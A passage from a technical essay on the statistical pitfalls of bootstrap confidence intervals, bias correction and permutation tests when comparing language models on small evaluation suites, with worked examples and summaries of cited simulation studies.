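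For two equal models with exactly four discordant items, the bootstrap's false positive rate is 12.5%. The average rate over all suites can be much lower. If 20% of the population's items are discordant and each model wins half of them, an exact calculation for 20-item suites gives 4.4%, slightly below the nominal level. About 41% of those suites have three or fewer discordant items, too few for the interval to exclude zero. But a researcher can count the discordant items in a suite, and if there are four, the 12.5% rate applies despite the lower average.

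Arawjo's simulations of pass/fail comparisons show a similar pattern. The bootstrap's false positive rate averaged 2.9% on synthetic data. On real benchmark results, where Arawjo created equal models by randomly swapping the two models' results on each item, it averaged 4.7%. The highest rates in any single setting were 11.0% and 12.7%. Each setting had only 300 simulated suites, but if the true rate were 5%, rates that high would very rarely occur by chance.

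On pass/fail suites, then, the bootstrap reports too many differences in some situations but not on average. Its intervals have a more consistent fault when the true difference is not zero, or when a researcher wants the pass rate of a single model.

### Intervals of zero width

If a model passes all 20 items in a suite, every resample also has a pass rate of 100%. The percentile interval runs from 100% to 100%, which implies that the model never fails. A true failure rate of p produces such a suite of n items with probability (1 − p)ⁿ:

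| True failure rate | 15 items | 30 items | 50 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20.6% | 4.2% | 0.5% | under 0.01% |
| 5% | 46.3% | 21.5% | 7.7% | 0.6% |
| 2% | 73.9% | 54.5% | 36.4% | 13.3% |

The bootstrap interval also has zero width when a model fails every item. Adding resamples or raising the confidence level won't widen it, because every percentile of the bootstrap distribution is the same number. If two models agree on every item, the interval for their difference also has zero width, so it contains the true difference only if that difference is exactly zero.

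These collapses can account for nearly all of an interval's errors. For a model with a true pass rate of 90% and suites of 20 items, the percentile interval misses the true rate in 12.4% of suites, counting the endpoints as part of the interval. In 12.2% of suites, the interval collapses because the model gets a perfect score. All other misses occur in only 0.2% of suites.

Intervals can also be too short without collapsing. Suppose the true failure rate is 5% and a suite of 100 items contains a single failure. The percentile interval for the failure rate runs from 0% to 3%, which excludes the true rate. A sample with few failures gives both a low estimate and a small spread, so the interval is shortest when the estimate is furthest below the true rate.

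The usual normal-curve formula has the same weakness, because its standard error also depends on the observed pass rate. Bowyer and colleagues show this on a benchmark of 20 questions about using software tools, where some models' intervals shrink to zero width and others extend above 100%. With 20 questions, the formula's interval extends above 100% for any score from 17 to 19. A bootstrap interval looks more sensible because it can't exceed 100%, since no resample can, but this limit doesn't make it more accurate.

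### What the simulations measured

Two large simulations show how much these faults reduce coverage. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true pass rates evenly from 0% to 100%. For each rate, they generated 200 suites at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). They repeated the experiment five times and used 10,000 resamples for each bootstrap interval. Both the bootstrap and the normal-curve formula had coverage well below the nominal level on small suites, including when they compared two models on the same questions.

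Part of this result follows from the design. If true pass rates are spread evenly, a model passes all n items or fails all n with probability 2/(n + 1), and the interval then has zero width. These zero-width intervals alone limit coverage to 50% with three items, 82% with ten and 94% with thirty, whatever confidence level the researcher chooses. With 100 items, only 2.0% of suites produce a zero-width interval, but the normal-curve interval missed the true rate 7.5% of the time, so most of the misses came from intervals that had some width but not enough.

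Arawjo ran the more detailed comparison, with both synthetic and real data. For single models, the synthetic data covered 12 true pass rates from 2% to 98%, with 2,000 suites for each rate and size. For the real data, Arawjo drew small subsets from large benchmarks and took the score on the full benchmark as the truth. The benchmark results came from six models on nine benchmarks and from 15 other pairs of a model and a benchmark. The coverage of nominal 95% percentile intervals on pass/fail items was:

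| Items | One model, synthetic | One model, real | Difference, synthetic | Difference, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.4% | 85.5% | 62.9% | 83.0% |
| 30 | 79.7% | 90.9% | 76.4% | 91.0% |
| 50 | 87.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% | 93.5% |
| 80 | 90.4% | 94.9% | 87.2% | 94.9% |
| 100 | 91.4% | 95.3% | 88.6% | 95.5% |

The choice of pass rates explains much of the gap between synthetic and real data. Seven of the 12 synthetic rates lie within 10 points of 0% or 100%, where intervals most often collapse to zero width. This happens when a suite's items all pass or all fail, as they do in 26.5% of 15-item suites, averaged over the 12 rates. Intervals at that size missed the true pass rate 30.6% of the time, so zero-width intervals account for nearly nine in ten misses. With 100 items, they account for about a quarter (2.3 points out of 8.6).

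The synthetic comparisons between models were even harder tests. They included cases where one model wins more than half of the items and loses none, and cases where the models almost never disagree. In the worst setting, only 1% of the intervals contained the true difference.

Arawjo concludes that researchers should not use bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items, and writes that on paired pass/fail data no bootstrap method reached nominal coverage even at 100. That is true of the synthetic results, but on real data the percentile interval reached 95.5%. With 80 or more items and pass rates like those of the real benchmarks, the percentile interval had about nominal coverage. Coverage for the 45 GPQA questions would probably be slightly too low, since it was 93.6% on real data at 50 items.

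That reassurance doesn't extend to suites of 15 or 30 items, where coverage was too low on real data as well. It also doesn't extend to every suite of 100. A strong model on an easy suite, or a well-protected model on a red-team suite, can have a true failure rate of 2% or less, and then the synthetic results at extreme pass rates are the better guide. An average over many pass rates is weak evidence about any one suite, so a researcher should first check how many passes and failures there are.

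Separate simulations in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) support the same conclusion. They covered programs that sort texts into categories, with 10 to 250 texts and true success rates from 50% to 95%. The percentile bootstrap and the normal-curve formula were the least accurate of the methods compared. One of Anglin's remedies is to add one invented success and one invented failure to the sample before resampling, which widens the interval for 20 passes out of 20 to roughly 86% to 100%.

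### Why refined bootstraps don't rescue pass/fail suites

Textbooks offer better versions of the bootstrap, and evaluation software has adopted them. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), a toolkit for large-scale model evaluation, describes the BCa interval as having better coverage than the percentile interval, especially for skewed distributions. BCa stands for "bias-corrected and accelerated". The method still reads its endpoints from the sorted bootstrap values, but it moves the percentiles. In place of the 2.5th percentile, it takes the percentile given by

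Φ(z₀ + (z₀ − 1.96)/(1 − a(z₀ − 1.96))),

where Φ converts a normal score into a probability. The bias term z₀ depends on the share of bootstrap values below the observed score. The acceleration term a measures skew and comes from leaving out one item at a time. If both are zero, the formula returns the 2.5th percentile.

In Arawjo's synthetic data with 15 items, BCa had slightly better coverage than the percentile interval for continuous scores (87.4% against 86.2%). Its coverage was lower for pass/fail items (67.8% against 69.4%) and for differences between two models (55.1% against 62.9%). BCa also did worse on the 15-item subsets of real benchmarks.

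BCa takes its endpoints from the resampled values. When every item is a pass, those values all equal 100%, so moving the percentiles doesn't change the interval. In the example with four wins and no losses, the lower percentile moves to the 1.5th or the 4.7th, depending on how the software counts ties when it computes z₀. The lower end of the interval stays at +5 points either way, so BCa still indicates a difference. Hesterberg adds that BCa corrects for skew and bias but not for narrowness or for uncertainty in the standard error, which are the main problems with few items.

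The studentized bootstrap, or bootstrap-t, does address that uncertainty by using the pivotal statistic described earlier, which divides by each resample's own standard error. Hesterberg found that it performed extremely well on normal data, even in very small samples, and best of the methods tested on exponential data. In Arawjo's simulations of ratings from 1 to 5, its coverage with 15 items was 96.6%, compared with 92.1% for the percentile interval.

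On pass/fail items, the standard error can be zero, which makes the division impossible. If a model passes 19 of 20 items, 36% of resamples contain no failures and so have a standard error of zero. The interval then depends on how the software handles those resamples. If the model passes all 20, the standard error is zero in the original sample and in every resample. Coverage for a single model on 15 synthetic items was 59.8%, almost ten points below that of the plain percentile interval. On real data, it was 73.2%, compared with 85.5% for the percentile interval.

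The BCa and studentized refinements also raised the false positive rate. In Arawjo's synthetic pass/fail comparisons between equal models, the percentile interval excluded zero 2.3% of the time on average, the BCa interval 7.2% and the studentized interval 8.6%.

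## How resampling reproduces an estimator's bias

The examples so far mostly concern pass rates, which a randomly sampled suite estimates without bias. Researchers may also want to know whether two models fail in the same ways, or how varied one model's failures are, so they sort outputs into types and compute a distance, an entropy or a count. The usual estimates of these quantities are biased in small samples, and the bootstrap adds roughly the same bias again.

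### Why plug-in estimates are biased

Suppose a model's failures fall into ten types, each with a true probability of 10%, and a researcher collects 20 independent failures. The observed share of any one type is an unbiased estimate of its probability, because samples with too many failures of that type balance samples with too few. Squaring the share destroys this balance. If p is the true probability and p̂ the observed share among n outputs, then

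average of p̂² = p² + p(1 − p)/n.

The extra term is the variance of p̂. Here the true square is 0.01, and the average observed square is 45% higher, at 0.0145. Most plug-in estimators that apply a curved function to frequencies have a similar bias, because overestimates and underestimates of the same size have unequal effects on the result.

Entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, measures how evenly outputs are spread over types, and it equals 3.32 bits for ten equally likely types. A sample of twenty outputs is nearly always uneven by chance, so the plug-in estimate averages only 2.95 bits. *Bias Correction with Jackknife, Bootstrap, and Taylor Series* (Jiao, Han and Weissman, 2017) gives an expansion that implies a shortfall of roughly (K − 1)/(2n) nats for K types and n outputs, or 0.32 bits here. The exact shortfall is 0.37 bits.

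A count of distinct failure types is also too low, because a sample can miss types but can't contain extra ones. In this example, 20 outputs include 8.8 of the ten types on average.

Estimates of mutual information have the opposite bias and come out too high. Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another, such as how much the type of a failure reveals about which model produced it. For two identical models the true value is zero, but with 20 outputs from each, the plug-in estimate averages about 0.20 bits out of a maximum of 1. *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience* attributes this kind of bias to noise in a measure that can't go below zero. Estimated distances between distributions are too high for the same reason. So is the absolute gap between two pass rates, which averaged 17.6 points for equal models on ten prompts.

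### How the bias enters a second time

The bootstrap draws from the sample as if it were the population, so the observed value takes the place of the true one. The method relies on this relation:

resampled value − observed value behaves like observed value − true value.

If an estimator is too high by b on average, the resampled values average about b above the observed value, and so about 2b above the truth. Hesterberg gives this doubling as a reason not to report the bootstrap average as an estimate. In the entropy example, where the bias is downward, the true value is 3.32 bits, the observed value averages 2.95 and the resampled values average 2.63.

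### Two identical models with 20 outputs each

The squared distance between two models' failure frequencies can be worked out exactly. Let p̂ₖ and q̂ₖ be the shares of type k among the outputs of models A and B. The statistic is

D = Σ (p̂ₖ − q̂ₖ)².

Both models produce each of the ten types 10% of the time, so the true distance is 0. For each type, the difference p̂ₖ − q̂ₖ has mean zero and variance 2 × 0.1 × 0.9/20 = 0.009. Because the mean is zero, the expected squared difference equals the variance, and summing over the ten types gives an expected distance of 0.09.

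These invented counts are a typical result:

| Failure type | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Model B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The squared differences between the counts add up to 36. Dividing by 20² gives D = 0.09, exactly the average for identical models.

The ordinary bootstrap redraws 20 outputs from A's 20 and, separately, 20 from B's 20. The resampled shares vary around the observed shares, not around 10%, so each resample combines the observed distance with new noise:

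average resampled D = D + (1 − Σp̂ₖ²)/20 + (1 − Σq̂ₖ²)/20.

For both models, the squared shares sum to 58/400 = 0.145. Each noise term is (1 − 0.145)/20 = 0.04275, so the resampled distances average 0.09 + 2 × 0.04275 = 0.1755. This is also the average over all possible samples. Resampling adds 5% less noise than the original sampling did because of the (n − 1)/n factor that makes bootstrap variances too small.

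For these counts, the 95% percentile interval runs from roughly 0.06 to 0.35, which excludes zero even though the models are identical. A resampled distance is zero only if the two resamples match in all ten counts, which happens less than once in a million resamples here. Virtually every sample of this size gives an interval above zero. As a test of whether the models differ, the interval therefore has a false positive rate of nearly 100%, so excluding zero is no evidence of a difference.

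Recentring the resamples doesn't fix this. The shifted bootstrap centres its null distribution on zero, which is right for a signed difference but not for a distance that averages 0.09 between identical models. For the counts above, it gives a one-sided p-value of roughly 0.1, even though the distance is average for identical models. The error grows with the number of types. With 100 equally likely types and large samples, the average distance between identical models is more than twice the shifted test's 5% cut-off, so the test gives a false positive almost every time. The doubling rule, which counts resamples at or above 2D, works better because it leaves the bias in the null distribution. For the counts above, about 40% of resamples reach that threshold of 0.18.

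A permutation test pools the 40 outputs and deals them out at random, 20 to each model. Let r̂ₖ be the share of type k in the pool. Whatever A doesn't receive goes to B, so the difference between their shares is twice A's deviation from r̂ₖ. Dealing without replacement gives A's share a variance of r̂ₖ(1 − r̂ₖ)/20 × 20/39. Multiplying by four, because the difference is twice the deviation, and adding over the types gives

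average shuffled D = 4(1 − Σr̂ₖ²)/39.

The pooled counts are 6, 5, 6, 4, 6, 1, 5, 2, 4 and 1, so the sum of the squared shares is 196/1,600 = 0.1225. The shuffled distances average 4 × 0.8775/39 = 0.09, the correct value under the null hypothesis. About half of the shuffles give a distance at least as large as the observed one, so the test gives no evidence of a difference.

A pooled bootstrap also combines the outputs but draws both new samples with replacement. Each sample then varies independently around the pooled shares, and the distances average 2 × 0.8775/20 = 0.08775. This is 2.5% too low, because drawing from a pool of 40 understates the variance by a factor of 39/40, and it makes false positives slightly more likely. Hesterberg prefers the permutation test for a different reason. If the pooled data contain three outliers, every shuffle contains exactly three, but a bootstrap resample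 can contain more or fewer, so its p-value reflects the actual data less accurately.

The four averages differ only in how each procedure draws its samples:

| Procedure | Average squared distance |
|---|---|
| New samples from two identical models | 0.09 |
| Bootstrap within each model | 0.1755 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.09 |
| Bootstrap from the pool | 0.08775 |

### The earth mover's distance

The squared distance treats all failure types as equally different, while the earth mover's distance, also called the Wasserstein distance, accounts for how far apart they are. It treats one distribution as piles of earth and the other as holes to be filled. The result is the smallest possible value of Σ Tᵢⱼdᵢⱼ, where Tᵢⱼ is the amount of earth moved from point i to point j and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them. Political scientists use it to compare the opinions of voters and politicians, and researchers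 use it to check how closely language models reproduce human survey answers.

Hung (2026), in *The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias*, examines the bias of this distance and what bootstrapping does to it. In the simplest case, answers take two values that are one unit apart, and the distance is the absolute difference between two proportions. If both groups have the same true proportion θ, and n and m members, the expected distance is approximately

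√(2/π) × √(θ(1 − θ)(1/n + 1/m)).

With 100 people in each group and θ = 0.5, this is 0.056, although the true distance is zero.

The bias also depends on the number of dimensions, for instance the number of issues on which a survey records opinions. Hung drew pairs of samples from the same uniform distribution in one, two and three dimensions, with 20, 50, 100, 250, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 points per sample, and ran 1,000 simulations for each setting. The average distance was positive in every setting, fell as the samples grew and rose with the number of dimensions. In one dimension, with values between 0 and 1, the average distance under a normal approximation is about 0.10 for 20 points per sample and 0.01 for 2,000.

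Larger samples help less when there are more dimensions. According to the theoretical rates Hung cites, the error in one dimension shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations, so halving it takes four times as many observations. Above two dimensions, the rate is n to the power −1/D, where D is the number of dimensions. Halving the error then takes eight times as many observations in three dimensions and 128 times as many in seven. An influential 2017 study compared voters and politicians on seven issues at once and found that economic development reduced their agreement, an effect absent in one dimension. Hung suggests that bias may have inflated this result but does not reanalyse the data.

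Sparse categories cause a similar problem. In another simulation, each item had one to six attributes with three levels each, giving between 3 and 729 possible combinations. Groups of 50 to 500 observations came from the same distribution, yet the distance between them grew with the number of combinations. When combinations far outnumber observations, two samples may share almost none of them. If all combinations are also equally far apart, the distance between the samples approaches its maximum even when the populations are identical. The same could happen on an evaluation suite that sorts a few dozen failures by combinations of topic, severity and language.

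Hung drew one pair of samples from identical distributions for each combination of sample size (50 or 500) and dimension (one to three), then bootstrapped each pair 2,000 times. The bootstrap distributions were shifted away from zero, as the bootstrap relation predicts, and the shift was larger with fewer points and more dimensions. One pair per setting can only illustrate the problem, and the simulation did not measure a false positive rate.

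The mistake matters because researchers use these intervals. Hung lists 14 applications of the distance to political questions. Nine made no allowance for sampling noise in the distance itself, three used bootstrap intervals, and two compared the observed distance with a baseline for chance variation. The list doesn't show that any particular conclusion is wrong, and the bias may be negligible in studies with thousands of respondents and a single scale. But some of the studies also computed distances for much smaller subgroups, where the bias is larger.

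Hung proposes using a permutation test instead. In three simulations with 1,000 repetitions and 500 shuffles each, its false positive rate at the 5% level was 4.4% for uniform data, 4.8% for skewed data and 5.1% for sparse data with 729 combinations. All three results are consistent with a true rate of 5%, which would usually give a measured rate between 3.7% and 6.3% over 1,000 repetitions. Squaring the distances between points, which makes the bias worse, gave rates of 4.2%, 4.6% and 5.1%.

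Hung also tested a pooled bootstrap, which rejected in 3.4% of cases for uniform data and 7.5% for sparse data. Simulation noise would not explain either rate. But the pooled bootstrap used the Sinkhorn divergence, a smoothed version of the distance, so the comparison can't separate the effect of drawing with replacement from that of the different statistic.

The permutation test's power varied widely:

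| True difference between the groups | Share of simulations in which the test detected it |
|---|---|
| Uniform data, shifted by 0.05 in both dimensions | 25.2% |
| Uniform data, shifted by 0.10 in both dimensions | 82.9% |
| Slightly more polarized opinions | 7.8% |
| Much more polarized opinions | 78.4% |
| Sparse data, weak shift in one of six attributes | 10.9% |
| Sparse data, equally weak shift in all six attributes | 52.6% |

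The test detected slight polarization not much more often than it gave false positives. The sparse groups had 1,000 observations each, more than the number of possible combinations. With far fewer observations, power can approach zero, because the shuffled distances are as close to the maximum as the observed distance. A non-significant result on a small, finely divided suite is therefore weak evidence that two models fail in the same way.

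The permutation test corrects the p-value but leaves the distance itself biased. To measure the size of a difference, Hung subtracts the average shuffled distance from the observed one and sets negative results to zero, but warns that the estimate is still biased. Setting negative values to zero brings back some of the bias. In the example with 20 outputs per model, the adjusted distance between identical models would average about 0.017 instead of zero. The shuffles must also keep the original group sizes, as the next section explains.

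### When duplicated points look like structure

Drawing with replacement creates another problem for statistics that depend on the distances between data points. Resamples contain exact copies of some points, which a new sample of continuous data would almost never include.

One such statistic is KSG, a widely used estimator of mutual information for continuous variables, named after its inventors. For each data point, it finds the nearest neighbours on both variables together, then counts how many points lie that close on each variable alone. If points that are close on one variable also tend to be close on the other, the estimate is high. A copy of a point in a resample is at distance zero from it on both variables, which affects the estimate as a very precise relationship would. In a resample of 200 points, about 63% have at least one copy.

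The effect can be large. In *Estimation of mutual information for real-valued data with error bars*, Holmes and Nemenman (2019) tested an estimator on two normally distributed variables with a correlation of 0.6, for which the true mutual information is about 0.32 bits. Across 20 independent samples of 200 points, the estimates averaged 0.32 bits with a standard deviation of 0.12. Bootstrapping a single sample of 200 points gave an average of 1.32 bits, about four times the true value, and a standard deviation of 0.21, nearly twice that of the independent samples.

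This differs from the doubling of bias described above because the estimator had almost no bias on the original samples. The error came entirely from the copies. Hesterberg's definition of a *functional* statistic helps to identify such cases. A functional statistic depends only on the observed frequencies, so repeating every data point twice leaves it unchanged. Plug-in entropy passes this check, but the nearest-neighbour estimator fails it.

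Holmes and Nemenman's conclusion that researchers should not use the simple bootstrap for mutual information or its error bars is too broad, because some estimators can stay accurate on resampled data. Piras, Peiris and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with three estimators in *A robust estimator of mutual information for deep learning interpretability*. The nearest-neighbour estimate was again about four times too high. A method that fits a smooth mixture of normal distributions gave an accurate average, as did one that uses a neural network, although the network took about a hundred times longer and had wider error bars. Copies do little harm to the mixture method because it fits the overall shape of the data and doesn't use the gap between each point and its neighbour. The test covered only one dataset with 20 resamples, but that is enough to show that the fourfold error doesn't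 occur with every estimator.

For the nearest-neighbour estimator, Holmes and Nemenman recommend subsampling. They divide the data at random into non-overlapping parts, so that no part contains artificial copies, then compute the estimate on each part and measure the variance of the results. For large enough samples, the variance is inversely proportional to sample size, so they can extrapolate from the parts to the full dataset. With 1,000 points, the extrapolated variance agreed closely with the variance across 100,000 independent samples. But this relationship held in their tests only above about 50 points, so the method can't be relied on for a suite of forty prompts.

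Copies also affect measures of variety. If 20 outputs are all different, a bootstrap resample contains only 12.8 distinct outputs on average. No resample can contain more than 20, even if the model could produce thousands. In the example with ten failure types, 79% of samples miss at least one type, and for those samples the bootstrap interval for the number of types can't include the true value.

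### Using the bootstrap to subtract the bias

Since the resampled values exceed the observed value by roughly the bias, a researcher can estimate the bias and subtract it:

corrected value = 2 × observed value − average resampled value.

The results depend on the quantity:

| Quantity | True value | Average observed value | Average resampled value | Average corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
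| Squared distance, 20 outputs per model | 0 | 0.09 | 0.1755 | 0.0045 |
| Entropy of 20 outputs, in bits | 3.32 | 2.95 | 2.63 | 3.27 |
| Distinct types among 20 outputs | 10 | 8.78 | 7.38 | 10.18 |
| Absolute gap in pass rate, 100 items per model | 0 | 0.056 | 0.080 | 0.033 |

The first three rows use the ten equally likely failure types, and the last uses two models that each pass half of a separate set of items. For the squared distance, the correction removes 95% of the bias because each model's share of the bias is proportional to one minus its sum of squared probabilities. The true value of that quantity is 0.9, and the sample estimate averages 0.855, which is 5% too low. The remaining bias is 1/n of the original, whatever the true probabilities are.

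For entropy, the correction removes 85% of the bias in this example. DeDeo, Hawkins and colleagues (2013), in *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows*, tested it on many randomly generated distributions and report that it outperforms the plug-in estimator when there are at least as many observations as categories. With 16 categories and 16 observations, the corrected estimator had a typical error of 0.36 bits, compared with 0.33 for the better of two Bayesian estimators and 1.04 for the other. The average true entropy was 2.4 bits. With 256 observations, the corrected estimator and the better Bayesian estimator both had errors of about 0.07 bits.

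The bootstrap had a clearer advantage in consistency. Entropy follows an exact rule when two categories are merged, so estimates made before and after the merger should satisfy that rule. With three categories and three observations, the bootstrap estimates deviated from it by 0.005 bits on average, compared with 0.14 and 0.23 for the Bayesian estimators. This consistency is useful when the division into categories is partly arbitrary, as it often is for failure types.

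DeDeo and colleagues also give an example in which the correction matters. They estimated the mutual information between the severity of insurgent violence in one Afghan province and its severity in a neighbouring province on the same day. Their corrected estimate was 0.04 bits, with an error of 0.02. With four levels of severity and a year of daily records, the uncorrected estimate for unrelated provinces would average about 0.02 bits, so bias would have been a substantial part of the uncorrected result.

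Their evidence is strongest for quantities well above zero. In the tests with four categories per variable, the true mutual information averaged 0.55 bits, so they provide little evidence of how the correction behaves when two variables are unrelated. They also excluded samples whose observations all fell into one category. All resamples of such a sample are identical, so the estimated bias is zero. Another measure of difference, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, can't be corrected in this way. It becomes infinite if one model produces a type that the other doesn't, as with type 6 in the table of counts, and resampling can create such gaps even when the original data have none.

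Rare types limit the correction further. Jiao and colleagues studied a single category's contribution to entropy and looked for the true probability that makes the bias worst. A few rounds of bootstrap correction can reduce this worst-case bias, but it still shrinks only in proportion to 1/n, as it does without correction. The hardest cases are types so rare that a sample of n outputs contains about one of them or none. For example, if 20 outputs are all of different types, the corrected count of distinct types is 27.2 whether the model has 30 failure types or 30,000, because the sample doesn't show which is true.

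Repeating the correction many times can increase the bias. Jiao and colleagues tested this by estimating the absolute distance between a probability and one half from samples of 20. The worst-case bias fell for about 2,000 rounds and then began to rise. In the limit of infinitely many rounds it reaches 47.6, even though the quantity being estimated can never exceed 0.5. Nobody would run that many rounds in practice.

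The correction also fails when the true value is at a boundary and the statistic has a sharp corner there. The simplest case is the absolute gap between two pass rates whose true values are equal. If the signed gap has standard error σ, its absolute value averages 0.80σ, which is all bias because the true gap is zero. Resampling adds a second error of about the same size, so the total spread rises to √2σ and the average absolute gap to 1.13σ. The resampled values average 0.33σ above the observed value, so the correction removes only 41% of the bias. Larger suites reduce σ but leave that percentage almost unchanged. The earth mover's distance has the same problem, since with two categories it is this absolute gap.

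A corrected distance can also be negative, and in the 20-output example it would be for about half of all pairs of identical models. Hung counts this against the method because no distance can be below zero. Negative values aren't a fault in themselves, because when the true distance is zero, an estimator that varies can average zero only if some of its values are negative. The more serious objection is that a corrected estimate isn't a test, because it doesn't show how large a distance identical models would produce by chance. Hesterberg also advises against routine correction because bootstrap estimates of bias can vary a lot from sample to sample.

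Using an unbiased estimator doesn't solve the problem either. For the squared distance, an exactly unbiased version subtracts (1 − Σp̂ₖ²)/19 and (1 − Σq̂ₖ²)/19 from D. For the table of counts, it gives 0.09 − 0.045 − 0.045 = 0, which is the true distance. But its bootstrap values average 0.09, because the bootstrap treats the two observed samples as populations, and the distance between those populations is 0.09. An interval from these resamples is therefore too high.

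Neuroscientists often subtract a shuffled baseline instead. *A toolbox for the fast information analysis* describes pairing stimuli with brain responses at random, which destroys any real relationship between them. The average mutual information across the shuffles estimates the bias, and the spread of the shuffled values is used to test whether the measured information is significantly above zero. The paper calls this a bootstrap procedure, although it doesn't draw with replacement, so a "bootstrap correction" in other papers may mean either method. *Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination* used 100 such shuffles and found that the correction was less biased when the true information was low and gave slight underestimates when it was high. The squared distance behaves the same way. With 20 outputs per model, subtracting the shuffled average leaves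 no bias if the models are identical, but makes the estimate 2.6% too low on average if they differ.

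## Null models built from one model's sample or at a different sample size

Shuffling labels corrects for the bias of a distance because each shuffle recomputes the distance on two groups of the original sizes. A null distribution accounts for bias and noise only if its values come from the same steps and sample sizes as the observed statistic. The ranking argument behind exact tests also depends on this match. A simulation that leaves out a source of noise makes the null distribution too narrow, and a simulation with a different sample size can centre it in the wrong place.

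### A baseline score treated as the truth

Suppose a team has results for a baseline model on 40 prompts and for a new model on 40 other prompts of the same kind. The team repeatedly draws 40 results with replacement from the baseline's 40 and checks whether the new model's score is among the most extreme 5% of the resampled scores. The resampled scores centre on the baseline's observed score, which is an estimate. If the baseline happened to get harder prompts, an equally good new model will look better.

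The size of the error follows from the variances. Let σ² be the variance of a single result for either model, b the number of results from the baseline and n the number from the new model. If the models are equally good and the samples independent, then

variance of the gap = σ²/n + σ²/b.

Scores resampled n at a time from the baseline have a variance of only about σ²/n. The true standard deviation of the gap is therefore √(1 + n/b) times the one in the null distribution. A nominal 5% test rejects when the gap exceeds 1.96σ/√n, so for roughly normal scores

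false positive rate = 2Φ(−1.96/√(1 + n/b)).

With equal sample sizes, the effective cut-off is 1.96/√2 = 1.39 standard deviations instead of 1.96, and the false positive rate is 16.6%. If the baseline sample is a quarter as large, the cut-off falls to 0.88 standard deviations and the rate rises to 38%.

| Baseline sample, relative to the new model's | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| A quarter as large | 38.1% |
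| Half as large | 25.8% |
| The same size | 16.6% |
| Twice as large | 11.0% |
| 4 times as large | 8.0% |
| 12 times as large | 6.0% |

The false positive rate depends only on the ratio of the sample sizes, so doubling both samples doesn't lower it. With very small samples, the faults of the ordinary bootstrap raise it further. For normally distributed scores and ten results per model, the rate is 22%.

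Medical researchers take the same shortcut when they compare patients on a new treatment with a survival curve estimated from earlier patients. Danzer, Feld and colleagues (2022) derived the same formula in *Reference curve sampling variability in one–sample log–rank tests* and simulated 100,000 trials per setting, all with a treatment that made no difference. When the two groups were the same size, a nominal 5% test gave false positives in 14.3% to 16.9% of trials, and the excess persisted as the groups grew from 25 to 200 patients. When there were 16 times as many earlier patients as new ones, the rate was 5.7% to 6.3%.

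In the example with 40 prompts each, suppose the baseline passes 20 and the new model passes 27. Resampling only the baseline's results gives a two-sided p-value of 0.038, which looks significant. Pooling all 80 results and randomly assigning 40 to each model gives a p-value of 0.17.

Researchers make a related mistake when they check whether a new score falls outside the baseline's own confidence interval. That interval includes only the baseline's sampling error, not the new model's, so n and b swap places in the formula. A larger baseline sample makes the problem worse here because it narrows the interval. If the baseline has four times as many results as the new model, the false positive rate is 38%.

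Psychologists know from replication studies that a confidence interval from one study is too narrow to predict the average of a second, because it leaves out the second study's sampling error. *Limited Usefulness of Capture Procedure and Capture Percentage for Evaluating Reproducibility* reports that a 95% interval from one study contains the average from an equally large, identical study only 83.4% of the time. A large project on cancer biology expected 95%. An interval that includes both studies' sampling errors fixes this. In 50,000 simulations for *Prediction Interval*, with 50 people in the first study and 100 in the second, the confidence interval contained the second average 89.7% of the time, and the interval with both errors contained it 95.2% of the time.

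The formula changes if both models answer the same prompts, because their results are correlated. With a correlation of 0.2, the false positive rate for equal samples is 12%. At 0.5 it happens to be exactly 5%, and at 0.8 it is 0.2%, which is far too conservative. A null distribution built from the baseline alone can't show which rate applies, because it contains no information about the correlation.

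A matched null distribution uses both samples. *AgentProv* (2026) checks whether an online service runs the model it advertises by comparing how two endpoints choose software tools in response to prompts from several templates. For each template, it pools the 2N responses and shuffles the endpoint labels to form two new groups of N. It then recomputes the full statistic, and repeats the process 1,000 times. This keeps the original sample sizes in every simulated comparison and avoids treating either endpoint's observed behaviour as the truth.

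### Biases that don't cancel

Sample sizes often differ because a weaker model produces more failures. A researcher comparing the variety of two models' failures may have 20 from one and 200 from the other. In *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models*, Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov (2026) trace the first-order formula for the bias of plug-in entropy to work from the 1950s. If each model's failures are spread evenly over the same ten types, the formula gives a bias of −(10 − 1)/(2 × 20) = −0.225 nats for 20 failures and −0.0225 nats for 200. The biases would cancel if the samples were equally large, but here they create a gap of about 0.2 nats between models whose failures are equally varied.

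The true gap in the averages is slightly larger. The next term of the expansion, which *CASMI* gives in a paper on selecting variables, adds another −0.021 nats for the smaller sample. Exact calculation puts the gap at 0.24 nats, about as much as if one model had eight equally likely failure types and the other ten. Bootstrapping each model separately adds the bias again and nearly doubles the gap:

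| | 20 outputs | 200 outputs | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order bias, in nats | −0.225 | −0.0225 | 0.20 |
| Exact bias | −0.260 | −0.023 | 0.24 |
| Bias of the bootstrap average | −0.48 | −0.045 | 0.43 |

A percentile interval for the gap would exclude zero for nearly every pair of identical models.

A permutation test accounts for the bias if it randomly splits the 220 pooled outputs into groups of 20 and 200. The shuffled gaps then also average 0.24 nats, so the observed gap isn't surprising. If the test instead uses two groups of 110, the shuffled gaps average zero and seldom exceed 0.06 nats in either direction. More than nine in ten comparisons between identical models would look significant.

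Unequal sample sizes bias comparisons of semantic entropy, which measures a model's uncertainty by grouping repeated answers to a question by meaning. *SENECA* (2026) notes that researchers typically use only about ten answers per question, and *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) shows that the plug-in estimate is usually too low with so few. For four equally likely meanings, the first-order bias is −0.15 nats with 10 answers and −0.03 with 50. A model sampled 50 times would therefore look more uncertain than an identical model sampled ten times.

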